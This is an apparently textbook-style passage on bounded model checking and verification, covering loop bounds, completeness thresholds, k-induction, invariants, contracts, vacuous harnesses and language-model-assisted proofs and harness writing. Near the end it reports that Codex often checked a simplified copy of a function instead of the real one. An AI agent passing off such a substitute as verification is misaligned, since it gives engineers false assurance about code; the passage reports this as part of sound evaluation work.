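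The Boeing 787 had a fault of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced in the Federal Register (2015) that a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into failsafe mode. If an airline had switched on the four main units at the same time, all four would enter failsafe mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) later required new software.

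Neither directive gives the counter's width or tick rate, but the figure of 248 days fits a signed 32-bit counter that adds 1 every hundredth of a second. The largest value such a counter can hold is 2,147,483,647, so it overflows on tick 2,147,483,648:

2,147,483,648 ticks ÷ 100 per second ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 248.55 days.

An unsigned 32-bit counter with 200 ticks per second would overflow after the same amount of time and twice as many ticks. Either way, the fault is billions of steps deep. If one pass of the loop handles one tick at 100 ticks per second, a bound of 100 covers the first second after power-on, and a bound of one million covers less than three hours. Reaching the overflow would take more than two billion copies of the loop body. Even at ten bytes per copy, the formula would take up over 21 gigabytes.

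A bounded search can reach such a fault in two ways. The first is to start from an arbitrary state instead of the initial one. If the counter may start at any value, the search can start it at its maximum, and the next tick overflows. Similarly, the session program breaks its rule within two sends if n starts at 255. But some starting states may be impossible in practice, like the libxml2 buffer with only one pointer cleared, and these produce false counterexamples.

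The other way is to shrink the counter. With a 3-bit counter, the session program closes on the eighth send and breaks its rule on the ninth. But somebody has to suspect that the counter matters, and shrinking it can introduce new faults if other code relies on larger values.

### How engineers choose a bound

For a loop over an array or list, the bound usually follows from the largest array or list that the engineer decides to cover. The small scope hypothesis is the usual justification for keeping that size small. Bounds can be very low in practice. In the open-source projects that Kolyakov and colleagues studied, the median largest bound was two.

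Another method is to raise the bound until the check reaches all the code. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, used it to write 73 CBMC harnesses for parts of four embedded operating systems. They started with every loop bound at 1, found the lines the check had not reached, and raised the bounds of the loops responsible. They then put 89 known memory faults back into the code to see whether CBMC would find them.

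CBMC found 66 of the 89 faults with these bounds and another 8 when Amusuo and colleagues raised them further. So about one in nine of the faults it found lay beyond bounds that already reached every reachable line, like the search-tree fault that needs five nodes. CBMC missed ten other faults because it ran out of memory. The faults came from a public database of real vulnerabilities, so they are better evidence than planted faults. But the sample includes only faults that somebody had already discovered, and very deep faults are probably less likely to be discovered.

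Engineers can also set a time limit and raise the bound until the solver can no longer finish within it. This makes full use of the available computing time, but the final bound depends on how hard the formulas are to solve, not on where faults are likely to be. The final bound is also hard to predict. Amusuo and colleagues found that formula size explained 85% of the variation in running time, while program size explained only 3%. For the buffer rule in the pulse oximeter, the search would have reached a 15-minute limit at bound 4.

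A better-founded way to choose a bound is to start from the events the rule is about. For "never send when closed", an engineer can have the solver search for a run on which the session closes. The solver first finds one at a bound of 256, so any useful check of the rule needs a larger bound.

Hardware engineers can often work out such a depth from the design, because one step is normally one clock cycle. Suppose a queue has 16 slots and accepts one item per cycle, and each item takes three cycles to arrive. The 17th item can't arrive before cycle 20, so a check of fewer than 20 cycles can't reveal an overflow. The team might set a target well above 20 to also cover runs in which the queue fills, empties and fills again. The target could still be too low if the team has overlooked part of the design, such as a timer that overflows much later.

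### Why no fixed bound is safe for every program

An organization might want a single bound for all its code, say 1,000 passes per loop. The following program would defeat it:

```
i = 0
loop forever:
    i = i + 1
    assert i ≠ 1001
```

On each pass, i equals the number of passes so far, so the assertion holds on the first 1,000 passes and fails on the next one. For any bound k, the same program with k + 1 in place of 1001, and a variable wide enough to hold it, first violates the assertion on pass k + 1.

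Setting the bound according to the program's length wouldn't help much either. Replacing the program's 4-digit number with a 13-digit one puts the violation past a bound of one trillion and adds nine characters. Nobody would write this program by accident, but the 787's counter behaved much the same way, with a limit set by the width of a variable.

If a program breaks a safety rule, some finite bound is enough to reveal the violation. A bound of 257 is enough for the session program but would miss the same fault in a version with a 16-bit counter. A bound that rules out deeper violations therefore has to come from analyzing the particular program.

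## From a bounded check to a proof for every depth

There are two main ways to get a guarantee for every depth. One is to work out a depth by which every reachable state has appeared, and search that far. The other is to show that no step can take the program from an acceptable state to a violation, so the depth doesn't matter. Both can use the same solvers as an ordinary bounded check.

A repaired session program shows how the methods differ. One possible repair is to check the closed mark before each send. The version below instead stops sending when n reaches 255:

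```
n = 0; closed = false; error = false
loop forever:
    either idle
    or     if n < 255 then
               if closed then error = true
               send a message
               n = n + 1
               if n == 0 then closed = true
    assert not error
```

The counter never wraps round, so the session never closes and no send breaks the rule. The program can reach 256 states, one for each value of n, all with the session open and no error. The other 768 combinations of values are unreachable, but the solver's input doesn't include this fact. Such combinations cause most of the trouble with proofs.

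### Completeness thresholds

Every finite system has a completeness threshold, a depth such that if no run violates the property within it, no longer run does either. If a run visits the same state twice, cutting out the part between the two visits gives a shorter run to the same final state. The shortest run to a state therefore never repeats a state, so a program with 1,024 possible states needs at most 1,023 steps to reach any state it can reach.

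The *diameter*, the smallest number of steps within which the program can reach every reachable state, is usually a much lower threshold. Some papers call it the initialized diameter because it counts only from initial states. A violation of the rule "always p" is a reachable state in which p is false, so a search as deep as the diameter must find one if it exists. In the repaired program, reaching n = 255 takes 255 sends and every other state takes fewer, so the diameter is 255, and a search to that depth that finds no violation proves the rule. The faulty program has a diameter of 512, so finding no violation within 256 steps did not prove the rule.

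The user normally doesn't know the diameter, and it is hard to compute. To confirm that d steps are enough, a tool has to show that *for every* run of d + 1 steps *there is* a run of at most d steps that ends in the same state. A SAT solver can't check this directly, because it only determines whether some assignment satisfies a formula. Solvers for formulas that combine "for every" and "there is" exist, but they are much slower.

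In their 1999 paper, Biere and colleagues therefore suggested an over-estimate that a SAT solver can compute, the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. The tool looks for a solution of

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ [sᵢ ≠ sⱼ for all i < j]

and raises k until there is none. For the repaired program this happens at k = 256, which confirms that 255 steps are enough. The formula then contains 257 states and has to compare 32,896 pairs of them. Daniel Kroening and Ofer Strichman showed in 2003 how to avoid comparing every pair by building a sorting circuit into the formula. After sorting, equal states are next to each other, so the formula only has to compare neighbours.

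The longest loop-free path can be far longer than the diameter. Suppose a 32-bit register can take any new value at each step. It can reach every value in one step, so the diameter is 1, but it can also visit all of them without a repeat, so the longest loop-free path has 4,294,967,295 steps. However, the longest loop-free path is also a threshold for rules of the form "eventually p", for which the diameter may be too small. A counterexample to such a rule is a path that avoids p and then returns to an earlier state, and this path may be longer than the shortest route to any state on it.

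The diameter is often too large to be useful. With a 32-bit counter and a correspondingly higher limit, the repaired program would have a diameter of more than four billion. Adding a 32-bit clock that ticks on every pass would have the same effect, even with the 8-bit counter. Tools can discard the clock if it has no influence on the rule, but not if it decides when the program may send.

Edmund Clarke, Kroening, Joël Ouaknine and Strichman pointed out in 2004 that finding the smallest threshold is as hard as checking the rule itself, because the smallest threshold is 0 if the rule holds and the length of the shortest counterexample if it fails. They also showed that, in the worst case, the threshold grows exponentially with the size of the program's description. The SAT solver may then need time exponential in the size of a formula that is already exponentially long, while older model-checking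 methods avoid the second exponential.

### Thresholds for the size of an array

Thresholds can also apply to input size. Reinhard studied them for memory safety in programs that go through an array without allocating or freeing memory. The aim is to find a few array sizes such that, if the program is memory-safe for those, it is memory-safe for all sizes.

The buffer loop from the Kani tutorial shows why this can work. The faulty version writes one position past the end of a buffer of any length, and the corrected version never does. If someone could show that the length makes no difference, checking one length would be enough for all of them. They would have to show this from the code itself, because a program could contain a special case for buffers of exactly 1,000 bytes.

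This is a mathematical version of the small scope hypothesis, in which it is proved, rather than expected, that small cases are enough. But it covers far fewer programs. Reinhard characterized thresholds for simple classes of array-traversing programs, leaving programs that allocate memory or work on trees for future research. The result also concerns only memory safety, so a loop that is memory-safe at every size may still compute the wrong sum.

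### k-induction

Mary Sheeran, Satnam Singh and Gunnar Stålmarck published a method in 2000 that can prove a rule without reaching the diameter. It is called *k-induction* and consists of two checks. The base case is an ordinary bounded search of the first k states of every run:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ [¬p(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬p(sₖ₋₁)].

The inductive step looks for k acceptable states in a row followed by a violation:

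T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ p(s₀) ∧ … ∧ p(sₖ₋₁) ∧ ¬p(sₖ).

If neither formula has a solution, p holds in every reachable state. The base case covers the first k states, and the step then covers each later state in turn. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction. If the base case has a solution, that solution is a real counterexample. If only the step has a solution, the result is inconclusive and the tool tries a larger k.

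The second formula doesn't contain I(s₀), so its sequence of states can start anywhere, including in an unreachable state. This allows it to cover every depth, but also makes it fail on the repaired program. The solver can choose a state with n = 0, the session closed and no error. No run reaches this state, but p holds there. One send then sets the error variable, so induction fails at k = 1.

Raising k doesn't help, because the solver can still find a path that starts in the same closed state, idles k − 1 times and then sends. All k states before the send are acceptable, so the formula has a solution for every k. If the program couldn't idle, k = 2 would be enough, because no step leads from an acceptable state to a closed one in which the program can still send.

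Sheeran and colleagues dealt with this by requiring all the states in the sequence to differ. This rules out idling, which repeats a state. The closed state would then need a different acceptable state before it. An open state can't lead there, since the repaired program never sends at n = 255, and a send in a closed session produces an error. The inductive step therefore has no solution at k = 2, and the base case has none either, so the rule is proved.

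For a finite system and a true rule, this version always succeeds once k is large enough, because no sequence of k + 1 different states exists when k exceeds the length of the longest loop-free path. But the required k may be very large. If the program contained the 32-bit clock, each idle pass would change the clock and so produce a new state. The solver could again find a path that idles in a closed session before sending, and k would have to exceed four billion to rule out such paths.

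### Adding an invariant

A better solution is to exclude the closed states from the start. The condition "the session is open" is an inductive invariant because it is true initially and no step makes it false. Idling changes nothing, and a send sets n to a value between 1 and 255, so the line that closes the session never runs.

A tool can now assume it in the inductive step. No single step from an open session with no error leads to an error, so the tool proves the rule at k = 1. Neither the clock nor a wider counter affects this proof. With a 32-bit counter, it still needs only one copy of the loop body, whereas a search to the diameter would need more than four billion.

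In the original, faulty program, the same condition fails the check. The solver finds that sending from an open session with n = 255 leads to a closed one. Proposing a false invariant is therefore harmless as long as a tool checks it.

How easy a program is to prove depends on how it is written. If the repair had checked the mark before each send, ordinary induction would have succeeded without an invariant, because the program wouldn't send even in an unreachable closed state. Both repaired programs obey the rule, but proving this for the limit on n requires a fact about the whole history of the session, whereas with the check on the mark, one pass is enough to show why.

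Some invariants are easy to find automatically. *Interval analysis* computes a range of possible values for each variable. In the repaired program, it can find that n is at least 1 after every send, and therefore that the session stays open. ESBMC can combine this analysis with its k-induction mode. That mode also has a third check, called the forward condition, which tests whether the tool has already unrolled every loop completely.

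### Interpolation and IC3

In 2003, Ken McMillan showed how to get invariants from the solver's proofs. When a bounded search finds no violation, the tool splits the unsatisfiable formula into A, which contains the initial state and the first step, and B, which contains the later steps and the violation. From the proof that A and B contradict each other, it computes an *interpolant*, a condition that follows from A, contradicts B and refers only to the state where the two parts meet. The interpolant holds in every state that the program can reach in one step, and no state that satisfies it leads to a violation within the remaining steps. The tool adds the states that satisfy the interpolant to the initial ones and repeats the search. If a round adds nothing new, the accumulated condition is an inductive invariant and proves the rule. For the repaired program, the interpolant "the session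 is open and there is no error" would end the process almost at once, while "n is at most 1, the session is open and there is no error" might add only one value of n per round. If the widened starting set leads to a violation, that violation may not be real, so the tool has to start again with a larger bound.

IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, never unrolls the program beyond a single step. It keeps a series of conditions, the i-th of which holds in every state reachable within i steps. When it finds a state that satisfies the latest condition but can step to a violation, it checks whether any state allowed by the previous condition can step to that dangerous state. If one can, IC3 works backward from it, and reaching an initial state gives a counterexample. If none can, IC3 excludes the dangerous state and tries to exclude many similar states with it. In the repaired program, the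 dangerous state might be a closed session with n = 0. IC3 could drop the condition on n and exclude all closed sessions, and this single exclusion gives the needed invariant. The proof is complete when two neighbouring conditions in the series become the same. Each solver query is small, but IC3 may need a huge number of them if it can express the program's invariant only by excluding states in small groups.

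Neither technique has made finding invariants routine in software. Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling* that existing approaches, including these two, tend to be limited in the loops they can handle or the invariants they can produce. They use a language model to generate the invariants instead.

### Invariants from language models

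In the system that Pirzada and colleagues built on ESBMC, GPT-3.5 proposes invariants for each loop in a C program. Vampire, an automatic theorem prover, tries to prove that each invariant holds when the program reaches the loop and that one pass through the loop preserves it. The system discards any invariant that Vampire fails to prove. ESBMC then replaces each loop with the assumption that the proved invariants hold and the loop condition is false, and checks the loop-free program as usual.

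One of their examples is, in simplified form:

```
x = 0; y = 50
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
    if x > 50 then y = y + 1
assert y == 100
```

Unrolling this program takes 100 copies of the loop body. The language model proposed two invariants. The first is that x lies between 0 and 100. The second is that either x ≤ 50 and y = 50, or x > 50 and y = x. If both hold before a pass through the loop, both hold after it. When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so by the first invariant it is exactly 100, and by the second y is 100 too. The proof would be the same length if the loop ran a billion times and the numbers were changed to match.

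Some invariants can be proved only with the help of others. In another example, i and j both start at 0, and each pass of the loop adds 1 to i and then adds i to j. Vampire can prove that j never falls below i only if it can use the fact that i is never negative. The system therefore retries failed proposals whenever it proves a new invariant.

In that example, the sum in j overflows ordinary 32-bit integers on pass 65,536 and typically becomes negative, so j falls below i if the loop runs that long. Vampire still proved the invariant, which is possible only if the proof treats the integers as unbounded. The proof therefore does not apply to the program with 32-bit integers, and the same simplification would hide the session program's fault.

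Pirzada and colleagues tested the system on 133 small programs, each with one loop and at most 53 lines:

| Tool | Programs verified | Verified by no other tool |
|---|---|---|
| SeaHorn | 115 | 10 |
| ESBMC with proposed invariants | 101 | 2 |
| VeriAbs | 73 | 2 |
| ESBMC with k-induction | 46 | 0 |
| ESBMC with plain unrolling | 16 | 0 |

The figure of 101 combines six settings of the system, and the best single setting verified 79. So the language model helped ESBMC a great deal, but an existing tool without one did better. GPT-3.5 was a cheap and rather weak model even then. Without a filter, between two-thirds and three-quarters of its attempts contained invariants that ESBMC couldn't parse.

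The system can prove rules but can't reliably refute them. If the proved invariants leave out something important about the loop, the simplified program may reach states that the original can't, and ESBMC reports a false counterexample. With only the invariant "i is never negative", for example, the solver may pick values of i and j that no run produces, so a user should also try an ordinary bounded search for faults.

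Later work has applied the idea to languages designed for proofs, such as Dafny. Dafny programmers annotate their code with conditions, including loop invariants, and an SMT solver checks them without any limit on depth. Most developers lack the skills to write these annotations, according to *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), which presents a tool that adds them by combining language models with a search. Proofs can also be much longer than the code. The correctness proof for CompCert, a C compiler, has about eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

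In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) trained small models to write Dafny invariants. The models run on an ordinary computer. King and Koutavas took invariants from verified programs and damaged them with 26 kinds of change, such as turning "at most" into "less than" or deleting a clause. They kept a damaged invariant only if Dafny rejected it, and trained the models to restore the original from the damaged version and the error message. They also included examples with no invariant, for which the models had to write one from scratch.

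On 472 test programs, this raised the share that the model Gemma-4-E4B could verify without worked examples in its prompt from 8.1% to 50.8%, and the share for a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 9.3% to 53.6%. About half of the programs remained unproved, but they may still be correct. As King and Koutavas explain, an invariant must hold on entry, still hold after each pass and be strong enough to imply what the programmer wants to prove. For the repaired session program, "n is at most 255" meets the first two requirements, since every 8-bit number is at most 255, but it is too weak to show whether the session is open.

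It is safe to use an unreliable model to find invariants, because the tool must prove each one from the code, and a wrong one only wastes time. But the tool assumes preconditions without proving them, which is why the contracts that BMC-Agent infers can hide faults.

### Function contracts

The framework that Wang and colleagues added to ESBMC uses contracts to reduce the number of copies in the formula. A search can then go deeper in the same time, but it is still bounded.

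Each contract has a precondition, a postcondition and a list of the global variables that the function may change. In one of their examples, the function limits each number in an array of length n to the range from lo to hi and returns the sum. The postcondition is that the sum lies between n × lo and n × hi, and the only global variable the function may change is a count of processed items.

The *enforce* phase checks the function once, with arbitrary inputs that satisfy the precondition. The *replace* phase then replaces each call with a loop-free stub, which gives the listed variables and the return value arbitrary values that satisfy the postcondition. The formula therefore needs only one set of copies of the function's loops, however often the program calls the function. On the benchmark with ten passes and ten calls, this cut ESBMC's running time from 42 seconds to 1.8.

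The tool must also check that the function doesn't change any other variables, since the stub will assume this. CBMC checks every write as it happens. ESBMC records the values of the global variables when the function starts and compares them when it ends, so the number of checks doesn't depend on the number of writes. Wang and colleagues' formulas imply 221 checks in CBMC and 10 in ESBMC for a function that has 200 writes and one postcondition and may change one of the program's 10 global variables.

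The two methods give different results if a function sets a forbidden variable to 99 and then restores it. CBMC reports a violation, while ESBMC accepts the function because the original value is back before the caller can read the variable. In a program with several threads, another thread might read the 99, so Wang and colleagues limit their method to sequential code.

They state that the enforce phase still unrolls the function's loops to a bound b. If every unwinding assertion passes, the contract holds without restriction. The assertions all pass for ML-KEM, whose loops have a fixed length, and both ESBMC and CBMC finished checking it with contracts. If an unwinding assertion fails, the contract has been checked only up to b. Wang and colleagues show that a search with contracts finds every violation that a full search would find at the same bound. It may also report false violations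 if a contract permits more than the function does.

Contracts don't remove an endless loop in the calling program either. If the repaired session program called a function to send each message, the tool could replace that function with a stub, but the loop around the call would still run forever. An engineer could avoid this by moving the loop body into a function whose precondition and postcondition are both that the session is open and there is no error. Checking this contract is the inductive step at k = 1, and the condition holds at the start, so the rule holds after any number of passes. The tool would report only that the function meets its contract, and the engineer would have to supply the rest of the argument.

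### Proofs for 123 libraries

Language models can now also write complete proofs about existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project by the company and its partner Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, small programs that pass generated data to a library and watch for crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the team turned the expected outcome of each test into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote proofs of these statements for 239 entry points, and the proof assistant Rocq checked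 them. The work took a few weeks.

The proofs are too long for anybody to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines, with around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Their length doesn't make them less trustworthy, because Rocq's small core checks every step. But people still have to read the statements that Claude proved and the model of the machine, because Rocq can't check whether these match what users need.

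OpenNET reports that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of faults that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Where a library needed a fix, the proof applies to the repaired version, not the copies already in use. Some targets remained unproved, and Anthropic is publishing the statements for these too.

### A limit on input is not a limit on depth

The 64 MB bound restricts which data the program may receive. Unlike the k of a bounded check, it does not limit how many passes a loop makes while processing that data.

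A program that reads a 64 MB file one byte at a time runs its loop more than 60 million times, and code that compares each byte with every other may need quadrillions of passes. A bounded model checker would have to copy the loop body for each pass, while a proof by induction covers any number of passes with one argument. The fault mentioned earlier, which needs an input of about 20 MB, is well within the 64 MB limit, but the loop bounds that engineers normally choose are far too small to reach it.

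A small input can cause a deep run. If a program reads a two-byte number and counts up to it, the loop can make as many as 65,535 passes. A check that limits the input to two bytes covers every run of this program, but one that limits the loop to 100 passes covers very few. The counter in the Boeing 787 could overflow without any input if it ran long enough.

In the session program, however, the two kinds of limit are the same if the input is the series of choices to send or idle. Each pass uses one choice, so a proof for all inputs of up to 256 choices would miss the illegal send, just as a search of 256 passes would. For servers and other programs that keep receiving events, limiting the total input also limits how long the program runs. A proof for every depth then needs an invariant that holds however many events arrive.

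### The machine in the proof

The proofs for the 123 libraries also depend on a model of the computer. According to EconoTimes, the model consists of a RISC-V processor with a fixed amount of memory and a modelled version of Linux, running a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in. OpenNET says the proofs leave out, among other things, concurrency, libraries loaded at run time and unusual behaviour of real hardware. The proofs also cover only the code that the fuzz tests call, so a function that no test uses may still contain faults.

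A proof about compiled code doesn't require trust in the compiler, because the proof would fail if the compiler had translated a correct source program wrongly. But the proof covers only the build that Claude analyzed, and a build for another processor consists of different instructions. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) notes that x86 processors are much more widely used than RISC-V processors and harder to model. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 combined language models with human experts to prove how a complete x86 program, including the standard C library built into it, behaves as a Linux process. They believe this is the first published proof of its kind.

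A program that never crashes can still break a rule about the order of events. The faulty session program never crashes, so it would pass a proof of this kind despite its illegal send. But the proofs also rule out failed assertions. If a developer compiled a monitor into the test program, Claude would also have to prove that the monitor's assertion never fails.

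## The harness, the assumptions and the stated rule

Even a proof that holds at every depth covers only the stated rule, the inputs the check allows and a model of the code's surroundings. In a bounded check, these usually come from the *harness*, a short piece of code that calls the function under check, supplies its inputs and states assumptions about them. If the harness is wrong, a faulty program can pass, and searching deeper may not reveal the fault.

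### A harness for the session program

Suppose the function `send_message` sends a message, adds 1 to n and closes the session when n returns to 0. A harness for "never send when closed" could look like this:

```
passes = any number
assume passes <= 300
n = 0; closed = false
repeat passes times:
    either idle
    or     assert not closed
           send_message()
```

"Any number" makes the tool consider every value, and "assume" discards any run where the condition is false. With a loop bound of 301, the unwinding assertions pass and the solver finds the illegal 257th send.

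If someone lowers the assumed limit from 300 to 200, perhaps because the check is slow, the assumption excludes every run long enough to fail. The faulty program then passes the check, even with unwinding assertions enabled.

Now suppose a colleague realizes that the fault needs a long session and adds "assume passes >= 257", but leaves the limit of 200 in place. Each assumption looks sensible on its own, but no number satisfies both, so there are no runs left to check. The program would now pass with any assertion, even "assert false".

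A stub can have a similar effect. Network code is hard to check, so an engineer might replace `send_message` with a stub that does nothing. But the real function also updates the counter n. With the stub, n stays at 0, the session never closes and the program passes at any limit.

A check with no rule also passes. When Kroening and colleagues first ran CBMC on their absolute-value function, the overflow check was off and the source code contained no assertions, so CBMC had nothing to check.

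### Detecting vacuous passes

A formula such as G (closed → ¬send) holds trivially if the session never closes. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues described this problem in 2001 and gave an efficient way to detect it, and commercial model checkers now routinely test for it.

The simplest test is a reachability probe. The engineer adds "assert false" next to the real assertion and runs the check again. The probe should fail, because some run should reach it. In the harness with contradictory assumptions, it passes, which reveals the mistake.

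In the harness with a limit of 200, the probe fails as it should, since many runs reach the assertion. The engineer can do better here with a more specific probe, by asking the solver for a run on which a pass begins with the session already closed. The solver finds one with a limit of 300, but none with a limit of 200 or with the empty stub.

A probe can be unreachable because of the program, even when the harness is correct. The repaired program that stops sending at n = 255 never closes its session, so the solver would find no run in which the session closes, even with a perfect harness. Somebody has to work out whether the program or the harness is the cause.

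Tools can insert probes automatically, but Priya et al. (2021), in *Verifying Verified Code*, ran into two problems. Their tool sometimes duplicated an assertion, and one unreachable copy caused a false warning, so the tool now warns only if every copy is unreachable. The compiler could also delete an unreachable assertion as dead code before the tool examined it.

Coverage reports, which list the lines that at least one modelled run reaches, can also reveal a vacuous pass. Amusuo and colleagues examined harnesses that engineers of the FreeRTOS operating system had written for their own code. One harness for TCP packets covered only 10.76% of the code because an assumption fixed the packet length at an invalid value. Another, for DNS replies, covered 5.75%.

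For the session program with a limit of 200, a coverage report would show that the line closing the session never runs. But with a limit of 256, every line runs and the check still can't fail, because the session closes only on the last pass.

Planted faults test the whole verification setup at once. For example, an engineer could delete the check of the closed mark before each send from the repaired program and run the harness again. If the program still passes, the harness is too weak. *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification* (2019) describes such a test with 32 faulty versions of one program, each of which the prover should reject. In *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026), a language model writes rules for hardware designs and has to strengthen them whenever a planted fault goes undetected.

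The score from such a test can be misleading. *GateTruth* (2026), an audit of hardware-design benchmarks, reports a bug in its own tool. When the folder of hidden tests was missing, every faulty design produced the same setup error, and the tool reported that the tests had caught all 11 faults. To avoid this, a tool should first confirm that the unmodified design passes. It should also leave out faulty versions that don't compile, since the tests never run on them.

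### What developers write in practice

Kolyakov and colleagues studied 2,005 checks in 24 open-source projects. Twelve C projects that use CBMC contain 1,320 of the checks, and twelve Rust projects that use Kani contain the other 685. Commit histories showed signs of AI assistance in only about 5% of the checks, so people probably wrote most of them.

The harnesses are short, with a median of seven lines. About 63% of the checks include at least one assumption about the inputs, 31% replace at least one function with a model, and 54% have explicit loop bounds. Among the checks with explicit bounds, the median largest bound is two and the highest is 1,515. Only three projects contain any loop invariants.

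Each of these choices limits what a pass means, though none is wrong in itself. Many functions are meant to work only with valid pointers, and a bound of two is enough for a loop that runs once. The median check took 0.62 seconds, so many projects probably have time to try higher bounds.

Developers mostly rely on the tools' default settings. The C projects enabled 97% of CBMC's default checks but only 53% of the optional ones, and the Rust projects enabled all of Kani's default checks and none of the optional ones. Most projects also state rules of their own, which Kolyakov and colleagues sorted into 12 categories. The most common rules concern a function's result, for example that it lies within a range. No category covers the order of events. The closest is a check, found in a single project, that one function calls another, sometimes a specified number of times. Rules like "never send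 when closed" therefore seem rare in practice.

Kolyakov and colleagues also looked for rules that don't express what the developer meant. A language model flagged suspicious cases, and one of the researchers reviewed them. They found errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of the 35 still passed. This is unsurprising, since developers investigate failing checks but have little reason to recheck passing ones.

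One error comes from s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections. In shortened form, the assertion is:

```
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The assertion is meant to check that a function has correctly combined a high byte and a low byte into one number. But in C, `==` takes precedence over `|`, so the program compares only the low byte with the result, then ORs the outcome with the shifted high byte. C treats any nonzero number as true, so the assertion holds whenever the high byte isn't 0. If the bytes are 1 and 2, the correct result is 258, but a function that returned 999 would also pass. The assertion therefore tests only 256 of the 65,536 possible inputs, those whose high byte is 0. Brackets around `(hi << 8) | lo` would fix it.

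Another error comes from x86_64, a Rust library for working with processor hardware:

```
let p = addr != A || addr != B;      // A and B are different
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both A and B, so p is always true. The check of the function's normal behaviour sets `panic_mode` to false and so assumes that p is false. No input satisfies this assumption, so the check passes vacuously. A reachability probe would have caught this error. In s2n-tls, runs do reach the assertion, so a probe would have missed the error there, but a planted fault could have exposed it.

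The checks covered a median of 98% of the lines that each could reach. Of the 124 checks that covered less than half of their reachable lines, eight were vacuous because the run ended before the intended assertions, and about half used narrow scenarios, such as a fixed input.

Coverage of whole projects is much lower, especially in large ones. The projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions, but the checks in any one project run at most 264 of them. In FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP, a networking library with 99 checks, they run at least one line in 42% of the functions. A project can therefore pass all its checks while most of its code remains unchecked.

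### Putting known faults back

The test by Amusuo and colleagues with 89 known memory faults, described earlier for its loop bounds, also provides evidence about harnesses. They first tried old versions of the software that still contained the faults, but these often failed to build, so they took the current version and undid the patch that had fixed each fault, usually by removing or disabling a check.

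One member of the team put the faults back, and others wrote the harnesses. The harness writers knew only which functions to examine and that these contained faults. Knowing there were faults may have made them more persistent.

They started each harness with as few assumptions as possible. When a counterexample seemed to depend on an impossible input or return value, they added the weakest assumption that removed it, then considered whether the rest of the program could violate that assumption. If it could, they reported a fault. A harness was finished when the check ended normally, covered every reachable line and left no violation unexplained.

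These harnesses exposed 66 of the 89 faults (74%). Changes to the harnesses exposed eight more, of which five needed larger limits on loops or strings and three needed code from another source file.

CBMC missed ten faults because it ran out of memory. Six of these needed an extra source file, and memory ran out only when the team added it. CBMC also missed five other faults. Two involved the C function `sprintf`, which CBMC doesn't support, and one depended on a timer event. For the fourth, the code had changed too much since the patch, and the cause of the fifth miss is unknown.

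Amusuo and colleagues attributed none of the misses to a wrong assumption, so their procedure seems to prevent the mistakes in the FreeRTOS harnesses. It also found 19 new faults. But the median harness took 72 minutes to write, which is why several of the same researchers later automated the work.

### Harnesses written by language models

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre et al., 2026) presents a system that uses a language model to write CBMC harnesses for C code. One of its examples, slightly simplified here, shows how easily a stub can hide a fault. A function should write n records into an array, but its loop continues while i ≤ n instead of i < n, so it writes one record too many. The array has room for ten records, and another function supplies n. The check passes if the stub for that other function returns at most 9, because the extra record still fits, but it fails if the stub can return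 10.

AutoSOUP builds a harness in three stages. It first sets how much code to include, starting with the function's source file and adding files while the check stays within its time and memory limits. It then raises the bounds of loops that affect memory safety, for example by estimating how many passes a loop must make before it runs past the end of a buffer. Finally, it looks for assumptions that remove the remaining counterexamples and checks each assumption against the code that calls the function, much as BMC-Agent does before it narrows a precondition. If a caller can break the assumption and trigger the violation, AutoSOUP reports a fault.

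An ordinary program controls these stages and gives the language model small tasks, such as proposing an assumption. It accepts an assumption only if the harness still compiles, the violation disappears, and neither the coverage nor the number of checked properties falls. This guards against assumptions that make a check pass by removing most of its runs.

The team tested AutoSOUP on 60 known vulnerabilities in three embedded operating systems, and its harnesses exposed 40. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, received the same goal and success criteria but no step-by-step procedure, and its harnesses exposed 17. Seeker, an earlier automatic verifier, found 25.

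Codex modelled the code's environment inaccurately in 14 of its 43 misses, compared with two of AutoSOUP's 20. Another 17 of the Codex checks ran out of time or memory. Codex also often failed to compile the real function and wrote a simplified copy to check instead. A pass on the copy is not reliable evidence about the original. Only 32% of the Codex harnesses compiled and checked the intended function, compared with 93% of AutoSOUP's.

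AutoSOUP's harnesses took an average of about two hours and $3 each, compared with ten minutes and $0.80 for Codex. The team used them to find 20 new vulnerabilities that an outsider could trigger. *LAFVT* (Jorgensen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related tool that generates harnesses in parallel. It cut the time for 192 functions in the RIOT operating system from 288 hours to 30.

AutoSOUP's guarantee depends partly on the language model's judgment, because the model judges whether each caller satisfies an assumption. The system can also miss callers that reach a function through a pointer. However, the final assumptions are written in the harness, where a developer can read them.

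### Contracts for unsafe Rust

CBMC already supplies the rule for memory safety. When a language model writes the rule as well as the code, a pass is harder to interpret.

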